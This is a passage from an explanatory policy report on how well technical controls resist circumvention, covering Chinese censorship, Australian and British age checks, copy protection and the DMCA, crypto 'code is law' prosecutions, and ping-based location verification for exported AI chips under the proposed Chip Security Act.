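The experiment also bears on the prediction that dormitories would become good places for sharing. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly, a real but modest effect. News may spread less readily than songs, and Chen and Yang may have missed some of the spread because they measured only what passed between roommates.

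They then used their results in a simple model of the whole student population. In the model, the censorship survived even when many more students had free access. But when every student also received the encouragement, enough of them sought out the news for it to reach everybody. A control that relies on people not caring can therefore fail quickly once they start to care, even if the technology stays the same.

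Censors can themselves prompt people to start circumventing their controls. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts on the sudden blocking of Instagram in China in September 2014. The block led many people to get circumvention tools, which they then used to visit other banned sites for the first time. Chen and Yang's own experiment was too small to provoke a government response that could have made access harder. The government already cut off some of the cheaper VPNs during the legislature's annual session.

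### Age checks in Australia and Britain

In December 2025 Australia began requiring large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Many of those children wanted to use the platforms. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first results from a long-term study by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who used a platform at all, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

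Account ownership thus fell by about a fifth and use by about a twentieth. The later survey covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). The study had no comparison group without a ban, and the children reported their own behaviour, so the figures are only a rough guide to the ban's effect.

Many children didn't have to get around the age checks, because they never faced one. eSafety found that most under-16s who had accounts before the ban still had them or had opened new ones, and it blamed the platforms for weak checks. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) describes a survey by the data company Pureprofile, in which only 31 per cent of children had ever been through a face scan. Nearly half of those said that it had passed them as over 16. So out of every hundred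 children, about 15 got through a scan that should have stopped them, while 69 had never had one. Platforms can check ages in other ways, so some of the 69 may have faced a different test. Still, Lessig's claim was about consistently enforced controls, and Australia was not yet enforcing its controls consistently.

Some children got round the ban without deceiving anyone. Pureprofile found that some had moved to services such as Discord and YouTube Kids. The ban applies to accounts, and in the eSafety study about four in ten children used a restricted platform without one.

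iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. Goldsmith makes the same argument about fake IDs. It is a fair one, because one child keeping an account does not give every other child access. But even by that standard, the 4.4 percentage point fall in use so far is small. The government plans to double the maximum fine for platforms to A$99 million, which may make them try harder to enforce the ban.

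In Britain, new duties to protect children online took effect in July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, found no significant change over the first nine months in the share of children who came across harmful content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). The result is disappointing, but it does not show how well the age checks themselves worked, because children may have got past them, found the material on other services, or used sites that had no checks. At least one pornography provider had none until Ofcom (2026) took action against it. In September Ofcom fined the provider £700,000 for the missing checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information. In the same month it opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's checks met the law's requirements.

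### Many violators or one

A single underage account or a single person getting round the Great Firewall usually does little harm, at least in the view of those who made the rules, and the total harm grows with the number of people who get through. Suppose a million people would break a rule and each would do $10 of harm. A control that stops 90 per cent of them prevents $9 million of harm, so it would still be a success even if newspapers reported many cases from among the 100,000 people who got round it.

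The calculation changes when a single violator can do all the damage. If m people each try once, independently, and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a lock defeats 99 in every 100 attempts and a hundred people each try it once, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. To bring that below 10 per cent, the lock would have to defeat 999 in every 1,000 attempts. One person trying several times has the same effect as several people trying once. If attackers share what they learn, their attempts are no longer independent, and the first success may let in all the others.

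Cutting the number of attackers helps as much as improving the lock. If ten people attack the 99 per cent lock instead of a hundred, it fails a little under 10 per cent of the time. A weak lock may therefore be good enough if very few people can reach it, or if most of those who could break it are afraid to try.

Copyright lies between the two cases. As in the darknet argument, one person can release an unlocked film to the world, but the studio's losses depend on how many people download it instead of paying. DVDs could therefore keep selling after their copy protection was broken. With a military secret, by contrast, a single enemy reader may be enough to do the damage.

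AI controls must guard against both harms that add up and harms where a single failure could be catastrophic. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so an export control that lets a few hundred through may still largely work. Safeguards that stop nine in ten users of a chat service from producing spam remove most of the spam. The same success rate would be alarming for a safeguard meant to keep a model from helping somebody build a biological weapon. Few people have both the wish and the other skills to build one, but one success could be a catastrophe.

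### Buying time

A lock that somebody is sure to break can still be worth having if it holds for long enough. For example, testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist an attack with tools, and the owner relies on a guard or the police to arrive within that time.

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, measured the value of delaying video game piracy. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he studied 86 PC games released between 2014 and 2022 with Denuvo, a widely used copy-protection system. Pirates cracked some almost immediately and others much later, so he could compare games that had lost their protection with similar ones that still had it. Publishers rarely reveal weekly sales, so he used player counts and user reviews instead.

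Games whose copy protection was cracked in the first week lost about 20 per cent of their revenue, while those cracked after six weeks lost about 5 per cent. For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million (an invented figure), delaying the crack from the first week to after the sixth would save about $1.5 million. After twelve weeks, most games earn so little that a crack has almost no effect. Volckmann concludes, according to heise online's *Games*, that publishers could then remove the protection at almost no cost.

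The comparison is valid only if pirates do not crack the most promising games first. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how soon a crack appeared, which supports this assumption, though some other factor might predict it. All the games had Denuvo, so the study can't show how many buyers the protection itself drove away. Even so, it is good evidence that copy protection doesn't have to be perfect to work. A single crack makes a game free to anyone willing to download it, but by the time it appears, most of the people who would have paid may already have done so.

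Delaying copying was valuable for games because a game earns most of its money soon after release. The DVD lock lasted more than two and a half years from the first sales, long enough for the studios to establish the format. The engineers noted that it was broken soon after better compression, storage and connections had made it practical to share films. The lock may therefore have lasted partly because few people had been interested in breaking it.

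If a danger does not fade by itself, the value of delaying it depends on what people do with the time. Keeping a dangerous AI capability out of reach for a year helps a good deal if software companies use that year to fix the flaws the capability would expose. If they do nothing, they will face the same attack a year later.

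## What can law do when code fails, or when code gives the wrong result?

Law can back up technical controls, much as the police back up a safe that only delays a thief. In 1998, the US Congress gave copy protection this kind of support by passing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Its anti-circumvention law forbids people to break technical controls or supply tools for breaking them. Sometimes, though, a program does exactly what its instructions say, and people find the result unacceptable and want a court or somebody else to override it.

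### Section 1201

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute contains the DMCA's ban on circumvention and treats two kinds of lock differently. An access control determines whether somebody can open a work, while a copy control lets people open it but stops them from reproducing it. Under the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, nobody may circumvent a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives examples of circumvention, such as decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and bypassing the password on a music streaming service.

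Bypassing a copy control is legal in itself, but what a person then does with the work may infringe copyright. This leaves some room for fair use, the American doctrine that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism and teaching.

The ban on tools covers both kinds of lock. It applies to a product or service if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. A court can award up to $2,500 in damages for each device, and anyone who breaks the law wilfully for profit risks five years in prison for a first offence. The focus on tools makes sense if the darknet argument is right that everybody can use the result of one break.

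Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing access controls to groups of people whom the ban would keep from making lawful uses of a work. The statute also has permanent exemptions, including ones for some security testing and encryption research. Seltzer points out in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance* that the temporary exemptions excuse the act of circumvention but not the supply of tools. In 2010 the Librarian allowed phone owners to "jailbreak" their phones, which means removing the maker's limits on what software they run. The exemption didn't allow anyone else to sell those owners a jailbreaking tool or do the job for them, so it was most useful to people who could write their own tools.

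In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to test generative AI systems for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office advised against it, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from AI companies' control over their own platforms, including the power to close a researcher's account. An exemption would not have removed that power.

The European Union's equivalent, Article 6 of its 2001 copyright directive, requires member states to act against both circumvention and the trade in circumvention tools. The rule against circumvention covers copy controls as well as access controls. In place of exemption rounds, governments must make sure that copyright owners let certain users, such as libraries, benefit from some copyright exceptions.

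### Films, garage doors and toner

Eric Corley, the defendant who appealed the DVD case, published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. He had posted the decryption program DeCSS on the magazine's website. When a judge ordered him to take it down, he linked to other sites that still had it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, he argued that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech.

The appeals court agreed in November 2001 that code is speech, but it upheld the order against both the program and the links. It reasoned that the government may regulate what a program does even if the program also expresses ideas, and it compared this program to a skeleton key. Corley's side also argued that the law prevented fair use of films on DVD. The court replied that fair use doesn't guarantee a copy of the best quality, and that a critic could still film the screen.

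The studios had won their case against one magazine, but DeCSS remained easy to find. The studios had more success against companies. 321 Studios, an American firm, sold DVD-copying software openly in shops until a court ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed the same year.

Makers of quite different products soon tried to use the same law against their competitors. Chamberlain made garage door openers with a "rolling code", which changed the remote's signal each time so that a thief could not record and replay it. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened Chamberlain's doors without using the rolling code. Chamberlain sued, arguing that its opener contained copyrighted software and that Skylink's remote gave people unauthorised access to it.

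The court in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) rejected Chamberlain's claim. It held that section 1201 of the DMCA applies only where the access has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement, and people who open their own garage doors do not infringe copyright. Under the company's reading, any manufacturer could put one copyrighted sentence in a product, wrap it in trivial encryption and use the DMCA to block rival accessories.

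*Lexmark v. Static Control*, decided on appeal the same year, concerned printer toner cartridges that Lexmark sold at a discount to customers who promised to return them empty. A chip in each cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which refused refilled cartridges that could not give the right reply. Static Control sold chips that imitated Lexmark's, so that other firms could sell refills. Lexmark won an early court order against Static Control but lost it on appeal. Lexmark said its lock protected two programs. One took up less computer memory than the full name of the case would. The other ran the printer, and anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory, so the judges compared the lock to one on the back door of a house whose front door has none.

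In 2010, a different appeals court, whose territory includes California, disagreed with these rulings. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about a program that played the video game *World of Warcraft* automatically, it decided that bypassing an access control can break section 1201 without any connection to infringement.

A lock that stopped an AI chip from running without a permit would be more like Lexmark's lock than a DVD's, because it would restrict the use of a machine that somebody had bought. The chip might contain copyrighted software, but the lock's purpose would not be to protect it. Section 1201 therefore seems a weak basis for punishing people who break such a lock, and a government that wanted to punish them would do better to pass a law about chips.

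### Who the ban deterred

Seltzer lists the protection schemes on DVDs, Apple's music (FairPlay) and Sony's PlayStation 3 as widely used locks that people broke fairly quickly. Efforts to suppress a leaked key could spread it further. In 2007 the industry demanded that the website Digg remove a decryption key for HD DVDs, and Digg's users posted it so many times that the site gave up deleting it.

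The law did deter some people whom its supporters had little reason to fear. In 2000 a record industry group invited the public to attack its experimental protections for music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues succeeded. They then received a letter warning that publishing their results could expose them to action under the DMCA, and withdrew their paper from a conference. They presented it four months later, after going to court over the right to do so. Deterring researchers does the owners of such protections more harm than good, since researchers are the people most likely to report a flaw instead of selling it.

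In *Law Regulating Code Regulating Law*, Lessig (2003) criticised Congress for protecting software that restricts more than copyright law does. An e-book reader can stop its owner from printing a few pages, although copyright law would probably allow it. Congress could have required such software to allow fair use, or given readers a right to hack it when it did not. Instead, Congress did "precisely the opposite" and banned the hacking in the DMCA. Copyright owners could therefore use software to give themselves wider rights than Congress had granted, and the DMCA would protect those too.

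Seltzer concludes that the ban constrains industrial producers but does little to restrain pirates. Cases like that of 321 Studios support the first claim well. The second is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how much copying would have happened if every electronics shop had sold a machine for it. The ban did not make locks harder for experts to break, but it probably kept circumvention less convenient for everybody else.

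### The DAO

The best-known case of people overriding code happened on Ethereum and involved no court. Ethereum is a network of computers that jointly keep a public ledger, or blockchain, of who owns its currency, ether. The computers also run programs called smart contracts, which can hold ether and pay it out automatically. In spring 2016, thousands of people put ether worth about $150 million into one of these programs, The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization". It was an investment fund with no managers, and its members would vote on which projects to finance. According to its website, the code would prevail over any English description that conflicted with it.

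Members could also leave and take their share, but the program paid a departing member before it recorded the payment. A cash machine with this flaw would hand over $100 and only then update the balance, so a customer who could ask again quickly enough would get another $100 from the same account. On 17 June somebody set up a program that did this repeatedly and drained 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

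Under The DAO's own rules, the money had to stay in a separate fund for about four weeks before anybody could take it out. In an anonymous letter, somebody claiming to be the attacker argued that the code had allowed the withdrawals and threatened to sue anybody who interfered. Ethereum's users meanwhile argued over whether to interfere. An informal vote was heavily in favour, though the voters held less than a tenth of all ether.

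On 20 July most of the network switched to a new version of the software, which moved The DAO's ether, including the attacker's share, into a contract that only paid refunds. A minority thought a ledger was not worth having if people could rewrite it for a good cause, so they refused the change and kept the original ledger running. That ledger became Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals are still valid.

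The rescue worked because people noticed the theft, had four weeks to act, and got most of those who ran the network to agree. Nobody had to know who the attacker was or which country's law applied. David Post had argued that people should be able to choose which code they live under, so he might have liked the result, which gave each side the ledger it wanted. But a majority of users can't undo the copying of a file that people already have on their own machines.

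### "The code allowed it"

The anonymous letter's argument has since reached the criminal courts. Its supporters call it "code is law", though Lessig meant something else by the phrase. In *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes, who all teach law, call the argument a category error. They draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that a rule is legally valid only if it comes from a source the legal system recognises, such as a statute. The fact that a program lets people do something does not show that the law allows it.

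Law can give code some authority. A statute can attach legal consequences to a technical fact, as recent changes to American commercial law do for control of certain digital records. The parties to a contract can also agree to accept whatever a program does as proper performance. Without such a step, ordinary law may still apply, even to people who thought it didn't. Participants in another automated venture, bZx DAO, assumed that its software shielded them from personal liability. After a $55 million hack, a court treated them as an ordinary partnership, whose members can each be liable for the whole loss.

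Two prosecutions in New York have gone better for the defendants. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, an automated trading and lending service. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to push up the price of the service's token and then borrowed against his inflated holdings. He called this a successful and legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the convictions for commodities fraud and market manipulation and acquitted him of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

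The judge overturned the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had not been in New York, and WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that nobody alleged the trading platforms were there either. To justify bringing the case there, prosecutors pointed to a vendor whose Manhattan staff had helped spot the manipulation and an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw money. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge considered neither an essential part of the crime.

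Wire fraud requires a lie about something that matters, and the "code is law" argument helped Eisenberg on this point. Mango Markets had no terms of service. The judge found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button committed anybody to repay, and thought the button could just as well have had a different label. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, since the software itself had measured the collateral's market value.

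Prosecutors have appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay, and that the service's user guide told borrowers they must pay interest. They added that banks also use software to approve loans, and that people could pause or change Mango's program, as they did after the exploit. The comparison with banks is strong. If manipulating the figures that a program reads is not a lie, fraud law will offer little help against people who get round automated checks that way.

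Eisenberg's acquittal still stood in November 2026, when another Manhattan judge, Jessica Clarke, compared it with the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. In 2023 the brothers had made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of automated traders on Ethereum. *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* (Pearl, 2026) explains that these traders were "sandwich bots", which detect another user's pending purchase, buy just before it and sell just after, making the purchase more expensive. The brothers ran a validator, one of the computers that propose the next batch of transactions, and used a software bug to do the same to the bots.

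The brothers' first trial ended without a verdict in November 2025, after three weeks that Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) describes as highly technical. They then asked for an acquittal and, DL News' *Court dispatch* reports, cited Eisenberg's acquittal. Clarke granted their request on 16 November 2026. She found that they had made no material misrepresentation, even if they "may have frustrated the spirit" of the system's design (quoted in Toon's *Code is Law*, 2026). Prosecutors had treated the brothers' signature on a batch of transactions as a kind of promise. In Clarke's view, the signature only identified which validator was making the proposal, so that Ethereum's financial incentives could operate.

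Neither ruling holds that whatever code permits is lawful. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report, she also stressed that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against them. The defendants in both cases benefited from missing rules that others could have supplied, since a service can publish terms of use and a legislature can ban the conduct directly. Someone who ships AI chips in breach of export controls can't rely on the same defense, because the ban already exists and applies whether or not they lie to anyone.

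The legal response to an attack can differ between countries. Byrne's *In DeFi, code is not law* describes a French decision that excused the people behind an attack on Platypus Finance, a DeFi service, as well-meaning hackers, while American prosecutors were treating similar conduct as a serious crime.

### Software that nobody can change

Byrne, a technology lawyer, thinks that courts can nearly always reach whoever runs a piece of software. Tornado Cash tested what happens when nobody runs it. It is a mixer, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools many people's money so that outsiders can't easily tell whose is whose. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to alter the main contracts or switch them off. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use, partly because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen funds through it.

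Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. A district court sided with the Treasury, treating the smart contracts as a kind of legal contract, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024. The sanctions statute let the Treasury block the property of foreign persons. The appeals court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that everybody can use and nobody can change or withdraw. The judges accepted that this left a real problem and said it was for Congress to solve. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

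The ruling is narrow, since it interprets one statute and covers only contracts that nobody can change. The United States and the Netherlands still prosecuted the developers, but convicting all of them would not have stopped the program.

### What a legal backstop needs

A law behind a technical control deters only people who think it might reach them. Tim Wu's model puts the expected penalty at pS, the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. For somebody who circumvents a control, the chance has three parts:

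p = d × i × j

Here d is the chance that anyone detects the circumvention, i is the chance that investigators then identify who did it, and j is the chance that a court can try that person and enforce its judgment. With a hypothetical fine of $10 million and a 50% chance at each stage, p, the product of the three, is one in eight, and the expected fine is $1.25 million. A legislature could double the expected fine by doubling the fine, and inspectors could double it by detecting every case. But if any of the three chances is zero, raising the fine has no effect, as with Wu's perfect radar detector.

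The cryptocurrency cases were easy to detect because the ledger is public and the victims soon noticed their money had gone. Hardly anybody notices a film copied at home, or a chip modified inside a private data centre. This is why the Chip Security Act, a US measure on AI chips, includes a duty to report tampering.

Identifying people can be slow and unreliable. American record companies began suing individuals for sharing files in 2003, and had filed more than 30,000 complaints by the time they stopped, according to Seltzer. The companies could see only the numerical address of each connection, so they had to get names from internet providers, and the subscriber was not always the person sharing files. Their targets included grandmothers without computers. Researchers at the University of Washington got copyright threats sent to their laser printer. Better forensic work can identify a determined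 target. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated another mixer, because prosecutors had reliably linked him to the service and shown that the case belonged in Washington.

Eisenberg's case depended partly on which court within one country heard it. Applying the law is harder across borders. Norwegian courts acquitted Jon Johansen, who had published DeCSS, because he had been unlocking DVDs that he owned. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose employer sold software that removed the locks from Adobe's e-books. The FBI could arrest him only because he had come to Las Vegas to give a talk. A jury later acquitted his employer.

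When a circumventer stays abroad, investigators may know who it is but be unable to put them on trial. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and many countries don't hand over their own citizens. Governments can instead act against whatever is within their reach, with mixed results. Seltzer describes how American officials seized the .org web address of Rojadirecta, a site of sports links that had been found not liable in Spain, but the site's Spanish address kept working.

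A state that circumvents a control is even harder to deter. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within days, but no American court could make North Korea hand over the hackers. A government that disabled the controls on AI chips in its own data centres could also keep investigators from finding out, because it would decide who was allowed inside. Prosecutors could pursue only the companies and middlemen that had supplied the chips, and only if those suppliers had staff or assets in a country willing to act.

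## Can an AI chip be made to prove where it is?

A ban on sending AI chips to China deters smugglers only if someone is likely to notice that chips are missing. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained why missing chips are hard to detect in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, out of sight of American police. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers.

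Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale, either by inspecting it or by measuring how fast it answers trusted servers. Timing the answers can show that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a known place, which is precise enough to confirm that a chip in Singapore has not gone to China. Timing works only while the chip's secret key stays inside the chip and the owner lets the chip answer. It does not reveal who is using the chip.

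### Why not GPS?

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains why GPS, which can locate a phone to within a few metres, would work badly if a receiver were put in every AI chip. Satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can imitate them, causing the chip to calculate and report a false position. An age check that accepts any birthday a child types in has the same weakness.

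A chip could also estimate its position from nearby mobile phone masts and wifi routers, or from its internet address. In a city this can be accurate to between 50 and 500 metres, but it relies on public systems not designed to resist cheating. IAPS considers both approaches good enough for a company that is very afraid of getting caught, such as a closely supervised multinational, but does not think they would stop anyone with a strong reason to cheat.

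Timing is far less precise, with an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but it depends on the speed of light, which a smuggler cannot change.

### How a ping limits distance

A "ping" is a short message that asks a computer for a reply. Ping-based location verification has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, generates a new random number and sends it to the chip. This number is the challenge.
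2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms that whoever holds this chip's key has answered this particular challenge.
4. The server measures how long the answer took to arrive.

The number has to be new each time, like the signal from Chamberlain's garage door remotes. Otherwise a computer near the server could replay an old answer after the chip had been moved elsewhere.

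The time limits the distance. Let d be the distance from the server to the chip, t the round-trip time and v the fastest speed at which a signal can travel. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so

2d ≤ vt, and therefore d ≤ vt/2.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A chip can therefore be at most 150 km away for each millisecond a signal takes to reach it and return. Light moves through glass at about two-thirds of that speed, so in ordinary optical fibre the limit is about 100 km.

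Singapore and Hong Kong are about 2,600 km apart. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so a signal from a server in Singapore to a chip in Hong Kong and back takes at least 17 milliseconds, whatever equipment the chip's owner buys. Over a perfectly straight fibre cable the round trip would take about 26 milliseconds, and real cables take longer because they bend.

| Round-trip time to Singapore | Farthest possible at the speed of light | Farthest possible in fibre | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
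|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 450 km | 300 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

Other parts of China are closer to Singapore than Hong Kong is. The island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so an answer has to arrive within about 13 milliseconds to rule out both Hainan and the whole mainland. A chip in a Singapore data centre should easily answer in that time. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, because the border is only about 140 km away and a server in Hanoi would need an answer in less than a millisecond.

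The measured delay also includes the time the chip spends signing. If signing takes two milliseconds, the upper limit on the chip's distance from the server rises by 300 km. The server's operators can safely subtract those two milliseconds only if they are sure that nobody could produce the signature faster.

### Slower but never faster

A chip cannot be made to look nearer to a server than it is, because its answer cannot travel faster than light. Holding the answer back only makes the chip look farther away. An accomplice in Singapore could forward the challenge to a chip in Hong Kong, but that would not make the chip look any nearer, because the message would still have to travel there and back.

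Only a fast answer is therefore strong evidence of where a chip is. A chip in Singapore on a congested network might take 30 milliseconds to answer, and so might a chip in Hong Kong. Adding a server in Hong Kong would place the chip within 300 km of the city if it answered that server within two milliseconds, but a smuggler could prevent this by holding the answer back.

For this reason IAPS separates two problems. Locating a chip that could be anywhere is difficult, because its owner can distort the estimate by delaying some answers more than others. Checking that a chip is outside a restricted country is easier, because an honest owner wants the chip to answer quickly and a dishonest one can't make a chip that is too far away answer fast enough. IAPS thinks chipmakers could probably add this narrower check soon, through software alone. It estimates that setting up the system and running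 it for several years would cost less than $1 million, about the price of 33 AI chips at $30,000 each.

The claim that a chip can't appear nearer than it is holds only if the server calculates distance using the fastest possible signal speed. Internet traffic usually takes indirect routes and waits at busy junctions, so a designer might use a slower speed, say 60 km per millisecond of round-trip time. IAPS warns that an adversary could then use "dark fibre", a private cable without those delays. With an almost straight cable, a chip in Hong Kong could reply to a server in Singapore in a little over 26 milliseconds. At 60 km per millisecond, the server would place the chip about 1,600 km away, wrongly putting it outside China. Using the speed of light avoids this mistake, but requires a server close to every large group of chips.

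Even then, the server measures the distance to whatever holds the key. If somebody had copied the key out of a chip in Hong Kong, that could be an ordinary computer in Singapore. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A usable version would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model and keep recognising them as they age.

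### Pings against inspectors

In 2026 Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published a study called *Tracking AI Chips*, which compared five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the chips
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings

The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Repeatability matters because a chip can be moved after it is checked. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

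They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating in each what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. The result therefore doesn't depend on one set of assumptions about prices or smuggling rates, but all the scenarios use the same model, so an error in it could affect them all.

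The study's assessment of pings is less favorable than this result might suggest. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they have "serious limitations". He expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smugglers spend money on getting round the checks. The extra cost should deter some smuggling, but he thinks it is impossible to know how much. He also thinks that no enforcement could stop all smuggling, and that BIS should aim to find and break up the large smuggling rings. A control that misses some smuggling could still serve that aim, because a ring that moves thousands of chips has many chances to make a mistake.

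CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. Pings are easy to repeat, but when a chip doesn't respond, it is hard to tell why without sending an inspector.

An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a small sample. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips but 500 are missing (the figures are invented). The inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of being a chip that is still there, so the chance that all 60 are there is about 0.95^60, or 5 per cent. The check would therefore expose the theft about 19 times out of 20, as long as the owner doesn't know in advance which chips the inspector will choose and can't pass off other chips as the missing ones.

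### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to require such checks since 8 May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Companies with export licences would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The department would also study stronger measures, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how illegally acquired chips worked.

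Later versions required less and allowed more time. A text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) received in August extended the 180 days to a year. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version; the vote was 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a full text as an amendment in June. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said in July that senators planned to include the measure in their version, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The technology industry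 opposed all three, and so did the White House, according to Semafor, but several conservative groups urged House leaders to keep them in.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave his approval on 3 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill five days later. The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that lawmakers backed the chip measures after new criticism of Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, from both parties and questions about whether the company's leaders had complied with export controls.

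On 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Both chambers still had to pass the negotiated defence bill and send it to the president.

### What the measure would require

Huizenga's June 2026 text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), shows how the measure would work, although negotiators may have changed details since. It covers AI chips for data centres when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It excludes chips in the United States and chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

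Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets somebody reliably check whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", such as a country under a US arms embargo. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The text allows:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, by a US company or another organisation the department trusts
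- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software
- other methods that give the department significant confidence

The choice of method can vary by region and company, so data centres without an internet connection could use audits instead of pings. Declarations are weaker because they depend on the company's honesty and record-keeping. To limit that risk, the text requires the company to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips.

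The department would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and a year to issue final ones. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the draft in late September and the final rules at the end of December. The department could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

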